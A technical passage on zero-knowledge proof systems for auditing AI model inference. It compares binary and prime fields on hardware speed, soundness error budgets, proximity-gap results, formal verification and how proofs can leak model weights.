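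Sable's times leave out one evaluation proof that all the blocks share, while BinarySpartan's cover the whole proof. Solberg puts the soundness of Sable's main proof at 103 bits before Fiat–Shamir, including 30 bits from a computational puzzle the prover must solve. Setty's comparisons at similar security predate Sable, so the rates in the table may not be for the same level of security.

Sable's verifier also performs 11 million multiplications in an extension of its prime field. In a binary field, schoolbook multiplication would take about 30,000 ANDs for each one, or about seven times as many in total as all the hashing. The binary-field rates therefore cover only the hashing, which suits binary fields. Solberg hasn't yet built the circuit for these multiplications in the prime field either.

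### Instructions on ordinary processors

Multiplying two elements of a binary field starts with a carry-less multiplication, as in the earlier example where 3 × 3 gave 5. Ordinary processors have an instruction for this because the common encryption standard AES-GCM needs it. The library *hekate-math* lists the instructions as PCLMULQDQ on x86 and PMULL on Arm.

In 2024 Posen measured how many multiplications of large field elements an Intel server processor could perform per second. A prover needs these multiplications after the verifier's first random challenge.

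| Field | Multiplications per second |
|---|---|
| 256-bit prime field | 47 million |
| Extension of the 31-bit Baby Bear field | 53 million |
| 128-bit binary field, tower form | 70 million |
| Extension of the 64-bit Goldilocks field | 216 million |
| 128-bit binary field, POLYVAL form | 613 million |

The two binary entries represent the same field in different forms. The tower form makes packing simple, while the POLYVAL form can use the carry-less instruction directly and is almost nine times faster. A prover can convert between them, and *hekate-math* supports both kinds of form. Newer x86 processors can also multiply 64 pairs of 8-bit elements at once. *Binary Tower Fields* shows that multiplying tower-form elements this way takes three instructions, two of which convert between forms.

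### Graphics processors

Until 2026, graphics processors had no such instruction, so programmers had to build each multiplication from ANDs and XORs. In *GPU Acceleration of the Sum-Check Protocol Over Towers of Binary Fields*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of work on binary-field sumcheck for these processors to the missing instruction. They kept more of the early work on single bits and read less data from slow memory, which made sumcheck 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than Irreducible's earlier code. Irreducible's *Binius GPU Kernels* describes that code as experimental and says the official prover doesn't use it.

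NVIDIA has since added a carry-less multiplication instruction, clmad, in CUDA 13.3. It works on all NVIDIA graphics processors from the Ampere generation onward, including the A100. In NVIDIA's tests, it made binary-field sumcheck 3 to 4 times faster on an RTX 5090 and up to 13 times faster on a B200. Comparisons that predate this instruction therefore underestimate the speed of binary fields on graphics processors.

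Prime fields are also fast on this hardware. Solberg reports 371 billion multiplications per second in Sable's 124-bit extension field on an RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA's tests of GHASH, the part of AES-GCM that multiplies 128-bit binary elements, imply about 81 billion multiplications per second on an RTX 5090 and 396 billion on a B200. The B200 nearly reached its memory bandwidth limit, so it might be faster in a task that reads less data. These figures show no clear advantage for either field.

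*flock-zorch* uses the new instruction for a complete prover. It cut the time for 131,072 BLAKE3 compressions from 10.7 seconds on a Ryzen desktop processor to 0.62 seconds on an RTX 5090, a 17-fold speedup. But for a batch of 49 runs of Keccak, the RTX 5090 took almost twice as long as the Ryzen, because each step was too small to use the graphics processor's full capacity. The speedup is also partly due to a slow baseline, since Flock's fastest code works only on Arm processors. On one of these, the ten-core M4 Max, the result is three times higher than on the RTX 5090.

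### The case for custom chips

Binary fields have a stronger advantage in custom hardware, where a designer can leave out the circuits for carries. Posen estimated that, on a programmable chip, a multiplier for 32-bit binary elements takes 4,894 logic gates and 3.3 nanoseconds, while one for the 31-bit Mersenne prime takes 12,306 gates and 6.9 nanoseconds. Posen was chief technology officer of a company that designed such hardware. The estimates are for single multipliers, so they don't show how fast a complete prover would be. For neural networks, the advantage also shrinks because the proof has to represent the carries in the network's integer arithmetic as constraints.

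Chip designers can also speed up prime-field provers. *ZKPU* arranges 144 units for 64-bit modular arithmetic in a grid, mainly to compute Poseidon faster. Meanwhile, the developers of Binius64 designed it for ordinary processors, and the highest published rates for binary-field hashing come from a laptop.

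## Checking that a false claim cannot pass

A prover finishes sooner when it has to answer fewer checks, but fewer checks also make a false claim more likely to pass. A reported speed therefore means little to an auditor without the error budget, which lists each way a false claim could pass by luck and its probability, usually in bits.

### The terms of an error budget

Solberg publishes a full budget for Sable. The table shows its main terms.

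| What could go wrong | Bits | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A sumcheck challenge happens to hide a false claim | 119.7 | A field of 2^124 elements, polynomials of degree up to 19 |
| The random multipliers happen to cancel a violated constraint | 118.3 | The same field |
| A lookup of a value outside the table goes unnoticed | 103.9 | The same field, the number of lookups in a group, an 11-bit puzzle |
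| Folding makes a bad word look like a good one | 163.6 | A field of 2^248 elements, the length of the codeword |
| The checked positions all miss the errors | 103.4 | 153 positions, a 30-bit puzzle |

The weakest term sets the level of the whole proof, here 103.4 bits. With Fiat–Shamir, a cheating prover needs a new hash for every attempt at any challenge, so counting its hashes already counts its attempts. The errors of all the challenges therefore don't need to be added up. Adding them would lower the level by 19 bits for a proof for 4,096 tokens, which has about 510,000 challenges. A prover who computes 2^64 hashes succeeds with probability at most about 2^64 × 2^-103.4, or one in 700 billion.

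The sumcheck term is the easiest to compare across fields. For a sumcheck with 30 rounds and polynomials of degree 3, the earlier formula gives an error over all rounds of 90 (30 × 3) divided by the size of the field.

| Field for the challenges | Number of elements | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 31-bit prime field | 2^31 | 2^-24.5 |
| The same field, extended to degree 4 | 2^124 | 2^-117.5 |
| 128-bit binary field | 2^128 | 2^-121.5 |

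A 31-bit field alone would let a cheating prover succeed about once in 24 million attempts, and a computer can make that many attempts very quickly. The other two fields are safe. The binary field's four-bit advantage comes only from its size, and a prime field with as many elements would have the same error. Binary-field systems do have to extend their field further to draw challenges, because their data starts as single bits and Sable's starts as 31-bit elements. Skatharoudis describes the move to small fields as a trade of faster arithmetic against "repurchased soundness".

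The lookup term is weaker because it depends on the amount of data. A group in Sable can contain over a billion different entries, and each one adds to the chance of an unlucky match. This leaves 92.9 bits without the puzzle. Sable's table entries have several parts, and Solberg combines the parts using a separate random number for each. The common shortcut of using powers of one random number would have removed another 2.6 bits. A binary-field system has to use one of the modified lookup methods described earlier, but the error again shrinks as the field grows.

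The puzzles are proofs of work. Before learning which positions the verifier will check, the prover must find a number that, when hashed with the proof so far, gives a result with a rare form. A 30-bit puzzle takes about a billion hashes. An honest prover does this work once, but a cheating prover must repeat it each time it tries to get a set of positions that misses the errors. The puzzle doesn't change the probability that any one set misses them, and without it the last term in the table would be only 73.4 bits. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore check how many of the bits come from puzzles.

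Hash collisions are a separate risk. A prover who found two sets of data with the same hash could commit to one and open the other. For a 256-bit hash function, the probability of finding a collision with Q hashes is about Q² divided by 2^256, or 2^-128 after 2^64 hashes. This probability is the same whichever field the proof system uses.

### Words that are close to a codeword

The verifier reads only a few entries of the encoded list, so it can't rule out a few errors elsewhere. It can only test whether the committed list is close to a codeword, which is called proximity testing. Closeness is enough as long as the list still determines the data.

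The code from the earlier folding example turns two elements into four values on a line, and any two of its codewords differ in at least three positions. The word 1, 2, 0, 0 differs from the codeword 1, 2, 0, 3 in one position and from every other codeword in at least two, so it still corresponds to one list of data. The word 1, 2, 1, 2 has no single closest codeword. Six codewords, including 1, 2, 0, 3 and 1, 1, 1, 1, each differ from it in exactly two positions, so a prover who committed to this word could try to choose among the six later.

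The number of wrong entries a verifier can tolerate depends on the code's distance, which is the smallest share of positions in which two different codewords differ. A code that doubles the length of the data has a distance of about 50%. The next table shows four possible limits for such a code.

| Limit | Wrong entries | Codewords within the limit | Positions to check for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
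| A third of the distance | 16.7% | At most one | 381 |
| Unique-decoding radius, half of the distance | 25% | At most one | 241 |
| Johnson bound | 29.3% | Only a few | 200 |
| The full distance | 50% | Unknown for the codes in use | 100 |

The last column follows from the second. If more than 25% of the entries are wrong, a random position misses them with probability at most 75%, and 241 random positions all miss them with probability at most 0.75^241, or about 2^-100. A higher limit requires fewer positions and so makes the proof smaller, but it is difficult to prove that the protocol is still sound at that limit.

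Diamond and Posen's 2024 scheme for binary towers stayed below a third of the distance. They couldn't use half because the known theorem for that limit covers Reed–Solomon codes over fields. Their packed version used the tower algebra, a larger number system that isn't a field because two nonzero elements can multiply to zero. They estimated that reaching half would shrink proofs to roughly 0.585 of their size. Going beyond half seemed useless for their method of proof, which needs each folded version of the word to be both close to the code and consistent with the previous version. They left open whether anyone could do better.

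Later binary-field systems remove the first obstacle by using ring-switching. The prover opens the commitment in an ordinary 128-bit field, where the theorem for half of the distance applies. BaseFold, a prime-field scheme, inspired the 2024 scheme. Haböck also analyzed BaseFold up to the Johnson bound, and Solberg builds on that analysis.

### Unlucky folding challenges

In folding, the prover combines two words f and g into f + zg, where z is the random challenge. Even if f and g are far from the code, their errors could cancel for an unlucky z, making the result look like a codeword.

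Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues limited this risk in *Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* by showing that either all the mixes are close to the code or only a tiny fraction of them are. The error of a folding step is then the number of unlucky challenges divided by the size of the field.

Their bound on the number of unlucky challenges, up to the Johnson bound, grew with the square of the codeword's length n. In November 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues) reduced it to a multiple of n. The paper also showed that, within the unique-decoding radius, there are at most about as many unlucky challenges as wrong entries the test tolerates. The table applies these formulas to a codeword of 2^24 elements, twice as long as the data. For the Johnson bound, it uses Sable's limit, which is one percentage point below the bound.

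| Field for the folding challenges | Near the Johnson bound, older theorem | Near the Johnson bound, 2025 theorem | Unique-decoding radius, 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-bit prime field, extended to degree 4 | 40 bits | 73 bits | 102 bits |
| 128-bit binary field | 44 bits | 77 bits | 106 bits |
| 31-bit prime field, extended to degree 8 | 164 bits | 197 bits | 226 bits |

Sable can use the Johnson bound because it draws its folding challenges from the degree-8 extension. A binary-field system that folds in the usual 128-bit field cannot do this at this length and still have 100 proven bits of security. Setting the limit further below the Johnson bound helps a little, but even just past the unique-decoding radius, the 2025 theorem gives only about 87 bits. To reach 100 bits, the designer can stay within the unique-decoding radius and check 241 positions instead of 200, fold in a larger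 field, or add a puzzle before the folding challenges. The same limitation applies to a prime-field system with a 124-bit extension, so it comes from the size of the field, not its characteristic.

### The conjectures that failed in 2025

Many designers relied on the conjecture that proximity gaps hold well beyond the Johnson bound, almost up to the code's full distance. If true, it would halve the number of positions again. The Ethereum Foundation offered a prize of nominally one million dollars for settling the question. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* lists several results that appeared within days of one another in November 2025.

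In the weaker form of the conjecture, the number of unlucky challenges grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that for every such power, there are Reed–Solomon codes over binary fields (fields of characteristic 2) for which the number of unlucky challenges exceeds it. For one family, in which the codeword is 16 times as long as the data, the number jumps from about n to almost n² exactly at the Johnson bound, so the theorem just below that bound can't be extended past it for all codes.

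Two details limit how far the counterexamples apply to actual binary-field provers. First, the counterexamples evaluate polynomials at random sets of points that are closed under addition. Provers also use such sets, because the additive transform needs them, but they choose particular ones, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues think the conjecture may still hold for a good choice. Second, the counterexamples need codewords that are very long relative to the data. For a 128-bit field and codewords of about 2^26 elements, their formula gives a code that makes the data 128 times longer, whereas the codes in the tables above only double it.

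The same paper reports milder problems in prime fields. One example consists of two words over a field of about 2^124 elements, built from the Mersenne prime 2^31 − 1. Every mix of the two words agrees with some codeword in at least half of the positions, but no pair of codewords matches both words at once in more than about 49.6% of the positions. This loss of 0.4 percentage points would hardly matter to a designer who leaves a margin, but it disproves a conjecture that allows no loss.

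*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a counterexample for multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, the sets of points that the number-theoretic transform uses. The conjecture allowed the number of unlucky challenges to grow polynomially as the margin below the full distance shrinks, but in the counterexample this number grows exponentially. The failure occurs only close to the full distance, at a margin that shrinks like 1/log n.

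Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures behind the security and efficiency of systems based on FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, and proposed slightly weaker replacements. According to the abstract published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), they also proved that a strong enough version of one conjecture would solve part of an old problem in coding theory, which asks how many codewords can lie near a single word. A proof of the new versions may therefore take a long time to find.

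Ben-Sasson and colleagues found a similar connection. Once a word can have more codewords nearby than the field has elements, the folding error for some words is at least 1/(2n), where n is the codeword length. For a codeword of 2^24 elements, that is about one in 34 million. A designer who goes past this point can't recover the lost security by choosing a larger extension field.

Two later papers prove the best possible gaps for other codes. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) covers Reed–Solomon codes with random evaluation points, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers a variant that groups several values into one symbol. Neither result applies to the codes that current provers use, and random points lack the structure needed for fast encoding. Shaw (2026) still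 lists the range beyond the Johnson bound as an open problem for multiplicative subgroups.

A deployed system keeps its stated security level if its developers counted only proven bits. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list Plonky3, SP1, RISC Zero and StarkWare's S-two, which all work over prime fields, among the systems that use FRI. Suppose such a system uses a code that doubles the data and checks 100 positions. Under the old conjecture, its developers could state 100 bits of security. The proven level is at most 50 bits at the Johnson bound and 41 at the unique-decoding radius. The same arithmetic applies to a binary field.

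### Stated security levels

Sable's 103.4 bits rest on proven bounds, but Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers the exact combination in Sable's commitment: words of different lengths, two folds between Merkle trees, and the Johnson bound. Solberg instead applies the known theorems round by round. The affected term has 163.6 bits, so even a fairly large loss there wouldn't lower the overall level.

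FlashProve-Next states its security level as a bound on the probability that a false claim passes over the provider's entire service. For proofs that anyone can check, Song sets this bound at 2^-40, even after 2^64 attempts. This is nearly equal to Sable's 103.4 bits, which give a probability of 2^-39.4 after the same number of attempts. If the random selection comes from outside, Song allows 2^30 attempts and a probability of 2^-20. Both bounds apply to the claim FlashProve-Next proves, which tolerates a set share of wrong work. FlashProve-Next's fastest full prover checks 128 positions and stays within the unique-decoding radius.

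The original Binius is listed at 100 proven bits of security, but the other binary-field figures are less precise. Setty's phrase "at comparable security", for example, doesn't give an auditor a number to check.

To check a stated level, or to work one out for FlashProve, Binius64, Flock or BinarySpartan, an auditor needs the parameters that the verifier enforces:

- the size of the field for each kind of challenge
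- the length of the longest codeword and how much longer it is than the data
- the number of positions checked and the limit on wrong entries
- the size of each puzzle
- the length of the hash.

The verifier has to fix these values itself. If it accepts them from the proof file, a dishonest prover can ask for a single position.

Combining proofs reduces the security margin, because if a second proof shows that Sable's verifier accepted the first, a cheating prover can attack either one. Solberg considers 103.4 bits enough to keep the total above 100 bits with up to four such layers.

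### Mistakes that the budget leaves out

An error budget is valid only if the constraints describe the right computation, the software enforces them, and the prover can't predict the challenges. If any of these conditions fails, a false claim may pass every time, however many bits of security the budget shows.

A missing constraint is the simplest case. During Sable's development, one rule for left shifts limited the size of the result but not the input. A random search then found wrong results that satisfied the equation modulo p. Solberg added the missing limit and a test that tries to use the forged values. This mistake is specific to prime fields because it depends on numbers wrapping around. Binary fields can allow other mistakes. For example, Binius64 needs an extra check for products of zero.

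An auditor's reviewers can look for such gaps without thinking of every possible forgery. If a step's inputs allow only one output that satisfies the constraints, and the correct output satisfies them, then no false output can. Solberg proves this property for every building block in Sable, provided that the inputs and committed weights are in range.

Compilers can introduce errors even when the original program is right. Most developers write a program in an ordinary-looking language, and a compiler turns it into field equations. In *Bounded Verification for Finite-Field-Blasting In a Compiler for Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Ozdemir, Wahby and colleagues examined the part of the compiler CirC that translates bits and fixed-length integers into prime-field equations. They found four bugs, one of which let a prover lie about the results of certain comparisons. They then checked the translation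 rules automatically, but only for numbers up to a limited length.

One of their examples shows why such a translation can be correct in one field and wrong in another. To prove that a is the OR of many bits, the compiler adds up the bits and uses two equations that force a to be 0 if the sum is 0 and 1 otherwise. This works in a large prime field because the sum can't reach the prime. In a 31-bit prime field, it works for up to about two billion bits. In a binary field, it fails with two bits, because 1 + 1 = 0 and the equations force the OR of two ones to be 0. A team that moves a circuit from a prime field to a binary field therefore has to check every such shortcut again.

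Fiat–Shamir errors can occur over any field. Each challenge must come from a hash of everything it tests. If the software leaves a value out of the hash, the prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge. Sable first hashes the full claim, the commitment to the weights and a digest of every other constant in the model. It then adds the prover's messages, and the verifier draws each challenge after the data it tests has been hashed.

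Correct software could still accept a false claim, because security proofs for Fiat–Shamir, including Solberg's, assume that the hash function gives truly random answers. Some protocols are sound with random challenges but fail with a real hash function, particularly when a dishonest prover can choose the program and build the hash function into it. An auditor can reduce this risk by accepting only a program that someone other than the prover has fixed, such as the model architecture in a public registry.

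Tests catch some of these mistakes. Solberg's test suite changes each message of a valid proof separately and confirms that the verifier rejects the result. It also tries proofs made with different weights, tokens that don't follow from the random seed, and forgeries aimed at particular limits. In some cases it removes a constraint from both the prover and the verifier and confirms that the forgery then passes, which shows that the constraint is necessary. Song reports that FlashProve-Next rejected all 14 kinds of cheating in its tests. Such tests can miss forgeries that the developers didn't think of.

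### What machine-checked proofs cover

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical argument and rule out gaps in the reasoning. That check doesn't establish that the theorem covers what the auditor needs, or that the software matches it.

FlashProve's developers have proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, accepts honest proofs and keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg, the C++ and CUDA programs that implement the protocol have only been tested. The theorems therefore don't rule out errors in those programs, for example in the code that reads a proof file.

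Song's Lean files for FlashProve-Next contain 696 declarations in 28 modules. They cover the soundness of each round, the rule for drawing tokens, six building blocks of the constraints, and executable versions of the verifier. Song points out that none of the files contains "sorry", which marks an unfinished proof in Lean. Song labels every technical claim in the paper as a definition, a proof on paper, a Lean theorem, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question. The labels show, for instance, that how the graphics processor rounds is partly an assumption.

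SP1, Succinct's system for proving arbitrary programs, shows why the absence of unfinished proofs isn't enough. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 processor instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) reviewed the theorems and found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had the following problems.

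| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| The assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem holds trivially and proves nothing | 1 |
| An assumption excludes some valid inputs | 1 |
| There is no theorem | 3 |
| The proof is unfinished | 6, of which 4 also describe the wrong instruction |

The theorem with contradictory assumptions came from a copying error and contained no "sorry". An AI-assisted review found it, along with the four wrong descriptions. The excluded inputs hid a bug in a jump instruction that made the prover crash on some valid programs. The bug could not help a dishonest prover pass a false claim. Gunton found it by running a standard set of processor tests, and Succinct fixed it in the next release.

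Even the 51 correct theorems show only that if the constraints hold for one row of a table, the instruction in that row ran correctly. They assume that the links between tables work, that memory returns what the program last stored there, and that certain lookup tables are correct. They also don't cover the commitment or the random challenges.

Other projects verify some of those lower layers. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero from the programming language Rust into Lean. They proved statements about arithmetic in two 31-bit prime fields, the folding step of FRI, and the check of a Merkle path. AI systems wrote some of the proofs, and Lean checked every line, so a mistake by the AI couldn't produce a false theorem. The translation remains a weak point because one of the tools changes the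 meaning of certain Rust patterns, which the team had to avoid. The method also can't handle code that bypasses Rust's safety checks, and developers often use such code to make provers faster.

AI has also made it easier to check new arguments before other cryptographers review them. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Claude to formalize the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The theorems rest on thirty pages of new mathematics. Dalal considers the formalization strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

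None of these projects checks the code of a binary-field prover or verifier. Some of the work, such as the theorems about Merkle paths and the general theory of sumcheck, would carry over, but the additive transform, ring-switching and the circuits for integer arithmetic would need their own theorems. The lack of verified code matters most for a proof of concept like Flock. Until someone verifies such a system, an auditor who receives a binary-field proof should ask for an independent review of the verifier and the circuit and, if possible, a second verifier that a different team wrote from the specification.

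## Checking that the proof does not reveal the weights

A proof can be sound, small and quick to check and still reveal part of the weights. Dalal and Hemo, in a blog post on their tool *VEIL*, point out that systems such as SP1 aim for short proofs and fast checks and aren't zero-knowledge by themselves. "SNARK" means only that the proofs are succinct, and many systems lack the secrecy that the "zk" in "zk-SNARK" refers to.

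If proofs leak information about the weights, an auditor who collects them holds a partial copy of the model and would have to guard it as carefully as the developer guards the weights.

### How openings add up

The earlier codeword 1, 2, 0, 3 encodes the data 1 and 3 as the line 1 + 3x. A proof that opens the second position reveals that the line has the value 2 at x = 1, which leaves four possible pairs of data. If a later proof opens the third position, it reveals the value 0 at x = 2. Only one line passes through both points, so anyone with both proofs can calculate the data.

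Sable's weights leak in the same way. Solberg considers a column of 2^23 weights, or about 8.4 million, which the code turns into 16.8 million numbers. Each proof reveals 612 of these numbers at random, and any half of the 16.8 million are enough to work out the whole column. Since some positions come up more than once, Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to recover every weight. One graphics processor could make that many proofs in 20 days. A provider who proved 1% of a million daily replies would reach this number in two days.

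A limit of 19,000 openings is not necessarily safe. The estimate is for a simple method that treats each weight as an arbitrary 31-bit number, but the weights have only eight bits, so fewer openings might determine them. Each proof also reveals intermediate values of the computation, which depend on the weights.

Those intermediate values also depend on the prompts, so a Sable proof that covers several customers' requests would leak information about each customer's prompt to the others. Solberg requires that a batch either come from one client or go to an auditor entitled to see everything in it.

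### Masking the committed data

The standard remedy is to mix random numbers into everything the verifier sees. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The line 3 + 2x equals 3 at x = 0, 5 at x = 1, and 23 at x = 10.

The prover picks a random number r and commits to 3 + 2x + r·x(x − 1) instead of 3 + 2x. The extra term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the values there are still the weights, 3 and 5. With r = 7, the value at x = 10 becomes 47 modulo 101. The weights 4 and 9 would also give 47 there if r were 19, and every other pair of weights has exactly one r that fits. Opening the commitment at x = 10 therefore reveals nothing about the weights, as long as the prover never opens it at 0 or 1.

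One random number hides only one opening. A second opening would reveal an equation about the weights, so the prover needs as many random numbers as the proof has openings. A single Sable proof would need 612 random numbers per column, which is negligible next to 8.4 million weights.

The prover also mixes random bits, called a salt, into each leaf of the Merkle tree before hashing it, because a Merkle path includes the hash of a neighboring leaf.

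### Masking the sumcheck messages

Sumcheck messages need their own masks. In the earlier example, the prover claimed that g(a, b, c) = 2a + ab + 3bc sums to 16, and its first message was 10a + 3. A masked version starts like this:

1. The prover picks a random polynomial, say h = 6 + 4a + 9b + 2c, and commits to it. Its sum over all eight settings is 108, or 7 modulo 101, and the prover sends this 7.
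2. The verifier draws a random nonzero multiplier, say 3. The new claim is that g + 3h sums to 16 + 21 = 37.
3. The prover sends 58a + 40 instead of 10a + 3. The verifier checks that 40 + 98 = 138, which is 37 modulo 101.

Because h is random, the message reveals only the sum, which the verifier already knew. The multiplier prevents the prover from using a false sum for h to hide a false sum for g, because the prover would have to know the multiplier before committing to h.

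In the last step, the verifier still needs the value of g at a random point. The random terms in the committed data also mask this value.

According to Solberg, hiding the weights would require these masks and a change to how Sable sends its lookup results. Each is a standard technique, but Solberg says that combining them with a prover that works through the model layer by layer needs its own security analysis.

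### What a zero-knowledge theorem states

Cryptographers define secrecy using a simulator, a program that produces convincing proofs without knowing the weights. In the example above, the simulator would simply pick a random number where the real prover sent 47. If nobody can distinguish simulated proofs from real ones, the real ones can't contain information about the weights. (A simulator can't be used to cheat an auditor, because it works only when it can choose the random challenges itself.)

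The theorem may establish perfect zero knowledge, meaning that real and simulated proofs follow exactly the same distribution. Statistical zero knowledge allows a tiny difference between the distributions, and computational zero knowledge allows a difference that no feasible computation can detect. When Dalal and colleagues checked VEIL's theorems in Lean, they found that one protocol they had called perfect was only statistical. Dalal says this makes no difference in practice.

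A more serious risk is that a theorem is misstated. The AI model that drafted the Lean statements repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists", which changes the meaning of a zero-knowledge claim, and people had to find these errors by reading the statements.

### Commitments that many proofs reopen

Masking is easy for data that the prover commits to once and opens in one proof. Weights are harder to protect, because every proof about the model opens the same commitment.

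Song shows that this problem affects every hash-based commitment whose fixed codeword the verifier reads directly. New masks for each proof don't help, because the verifier still reads numbers from the same codeword. The developer can include extra random numbers in the original commitment, but each proof uses some of them up. With Sable's layout, a column with as many random numbers as weights would last for only about 14,000 proofs.

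FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment has to apply to the total across all recipients, since they could pool their proofs. The developer therefore needs to keep a reliable count of that total.

FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by never showing the codeword to the verifier. The prover opens 123 random columns of the encoded weights, but places their contents and Merkle paths inside another zero-knowledge proof. The verifier learns which positions the prover opened and that the check succeeded, but not the values.

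This protection requires storing encoded weights that take up about 64 bytes per parameter, which would be 2 TB for a model with 32.5 billion parameters. It also requires a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed, which took an hour on a graphics processor for the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model.

Song's zero-knowledge theorem covers up to 2^48 proofs and treats the hash functions as ideal. However, Song lists the simulator for the fastest version of the prover as an open problem. That version took 450 seconds for the small Qwen3 model, so the published time is for a prover that the theorem doesn't yet cover.

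Each proof also needs new masks. Song warns against restoring masks from a backup, because someone could subtract two proofs with the same mask and cancel it. Subtraction in a binary field is XOR, so the masked values 2 XOR r and 3 XOR r give 2 XOR 3 = 1 for any r.

### Zero knowledge in binary-field systems

The masks work in binary fields too. In the four-element field, the data 1 and 3 give the line 1 + 2x, which equals 2 at x = 2. The term r·x(x + 1) adds exactly r at that point, because 2 × 3 = 1. The verifier sees 2 XOR r, which is the line's value encrypted with the random key r.

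In *Zero-Knowledge Polynomial Commitment in Binary Fields* (2025), Diamond gave a zero-knowledge version of the commitment scheme that he and Posen published in 2024. He used ideas from Aurora, a 2019 proof system, and showed that they work in characteristic 2 and are compatible with BaseFold's combination of folding and sumcheck.

Binius64 was not zero-knowledge at first. Posen, posting as jimpo potamus, later announced that it was "now, finally, zero-knowledge" and suitable for privacy applications. Any speed measured before then is for proofs that didn't hide the witness. The announcement does not prove the property, so an auditor should ask for a zero-knowledge theorem that covers the released code.

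Neither Flock nor BinarySpartan has been shown to hide its witness. Succinct introduced Flock in June 2026 as "a new SNARK", and a SNARK doesn't necessarily keep its witness secret. An auditor should assume that both systems leak witness data until their developers show otherwise. A leak would matter if the hashed data were private training documents, but not if they were public.

Adding zero knowledge to an existing system doesn't have to make it much slower. Dalal and Hemo describe two established ways to do it. A developer can rewrite every part of the system with masks, which makes the code harder to maintain. Or they can wrap the proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof that the verifier would have accepted the first. The second proof has to cover all the hashes the verifier computes. SP1 currently gets its zero knowledge from a wrapper that relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum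 computer could break.

*VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It masks the parts of the proof that involve hashing and wraps only the field arithmetic, so the inner zero-knowledge proof contains no hashes. The paper reports the following measured overheads for a witness table of 2^29 elements.

| | Increase with VEIL |
|---|---|
| Proving time | about 3% |
| Verification time | 22% |
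| Proof size | 12% |

These measurements used a 31-bit prime field. Binary-field systems have a similar structure, with hashing at the start and end and arithmetic in between, so VEIL's approach might suit them, but its overhead there could differ from 3%. The 3% also excludes the overhead of protecting a weight commitment that thousands of proofs reopen.

### What stays public about the architecture

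A zero-knowledge proof that hides a model's weights can still reveal the model's design. In most systems, the verifier needs to know the number of layers, their widths and the order of operations to run its checks. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, identify this dependence as a limit of earlier systems. In their design, the prover first reduces the network to claims about individual matrix operations, then makes a second proof that this reduction was correct. The verifier sees only the second proof, which hides how the operations connect.

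The proof's size can also reveal information. Sable's proofs range from 106 to 477 MiB, depending on the model and the amount of text. Hiding these differences requires padding every proof to the same size, which adds work for small models. Song's design uses fixed-size proofs and a fixed number of checks, and it hides which layers the checks cover. But it publishes upper limits on the model's dimensions, which reveal its approximate shape. Song leaves the problem of hiding differences between architectures to later work.

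The claim itself may disclose more than the proof. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if a developer proves that a run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 15.6 trillion tokens, anyone can calculate that the model has about 405 billion parameters. Proving only that the number of operations stayed below a ceiling reveals much less.

### When a missing proof reveals something

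A provider that sometimes fails to produce a proof can leak information through the failures. For example, a provider that serves a floating-point model but proves an integer version cannot produce a valid proof when the two output different tokens. A customer who notices the missing proof learns that the outputs differ on that prompt, and whether they differ depends on the secret weights and any hidden instructions.

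Song calculates that if hidden numbers cause one response in 2^20 to fail, someone who sends about a million requests has a substantial chance of telling the real system from a simulated one. Strict zero knowledge therefore requires that hidden numbers never cause an honest response to fail. Reporting such a failure as an outage would reveal the same information.

FlashProve-Next sets its rounding tolerance wide enough for every honest computation, which is meant to prevent these failures. This depends on the graphics processor's rounding errors staying within stated limits. Song's tests supported that assumption in one configuration and contradicted it in another. If the errors exceed the limits, honest proofs could fail and leak information, though this wouldn't help a provider cheat.

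Whether a proof arrives reveals at most one bit per request, while a model with 32.5 billion 8-bit weights contains 260 billion bits. This leak is therefore a much smaller risk for weight theft than repeated openings. Each reply also reveals far more than one bit. The leak matters more for a hidden prompt, which is much shorter than the weights.

### What an auditor should ask to see

| System | Field | Hides its secret data | Limit for one commitment |
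|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Prime | No | About 19,000 proofs reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | Prime | Yes | 688,127 batches |
| FlashProve-Next | Prime | Yes, but the theorem for its fastest prover is open | No limit on openings; the theorem covers 2^48 proofs |
| Binius64 | Binary | Yes, according to Posen | Not established |
| Flock and BinarySpartan | Binary | Not established | Not established |

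A general promise of zero knowledge is not enough. According to noze, Attestable's launch post said that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that the company had "solved it". To judge a claim like that, an auditor needs four things from the developer:

- **A zero-knowledge theorem.** It should cover the same version of the prover that makes the proofs, including any later changes for speed.
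- **The theorem's assumptions.** These may concern the hash function, the source of random numbers, how the provider erases old masks, or how the hardware rounds.
- **A limit on the number of proofs.** The developer should say whether it applies to each commitment or each auditor, who keeps count, and what happens when the count reaches the limit.
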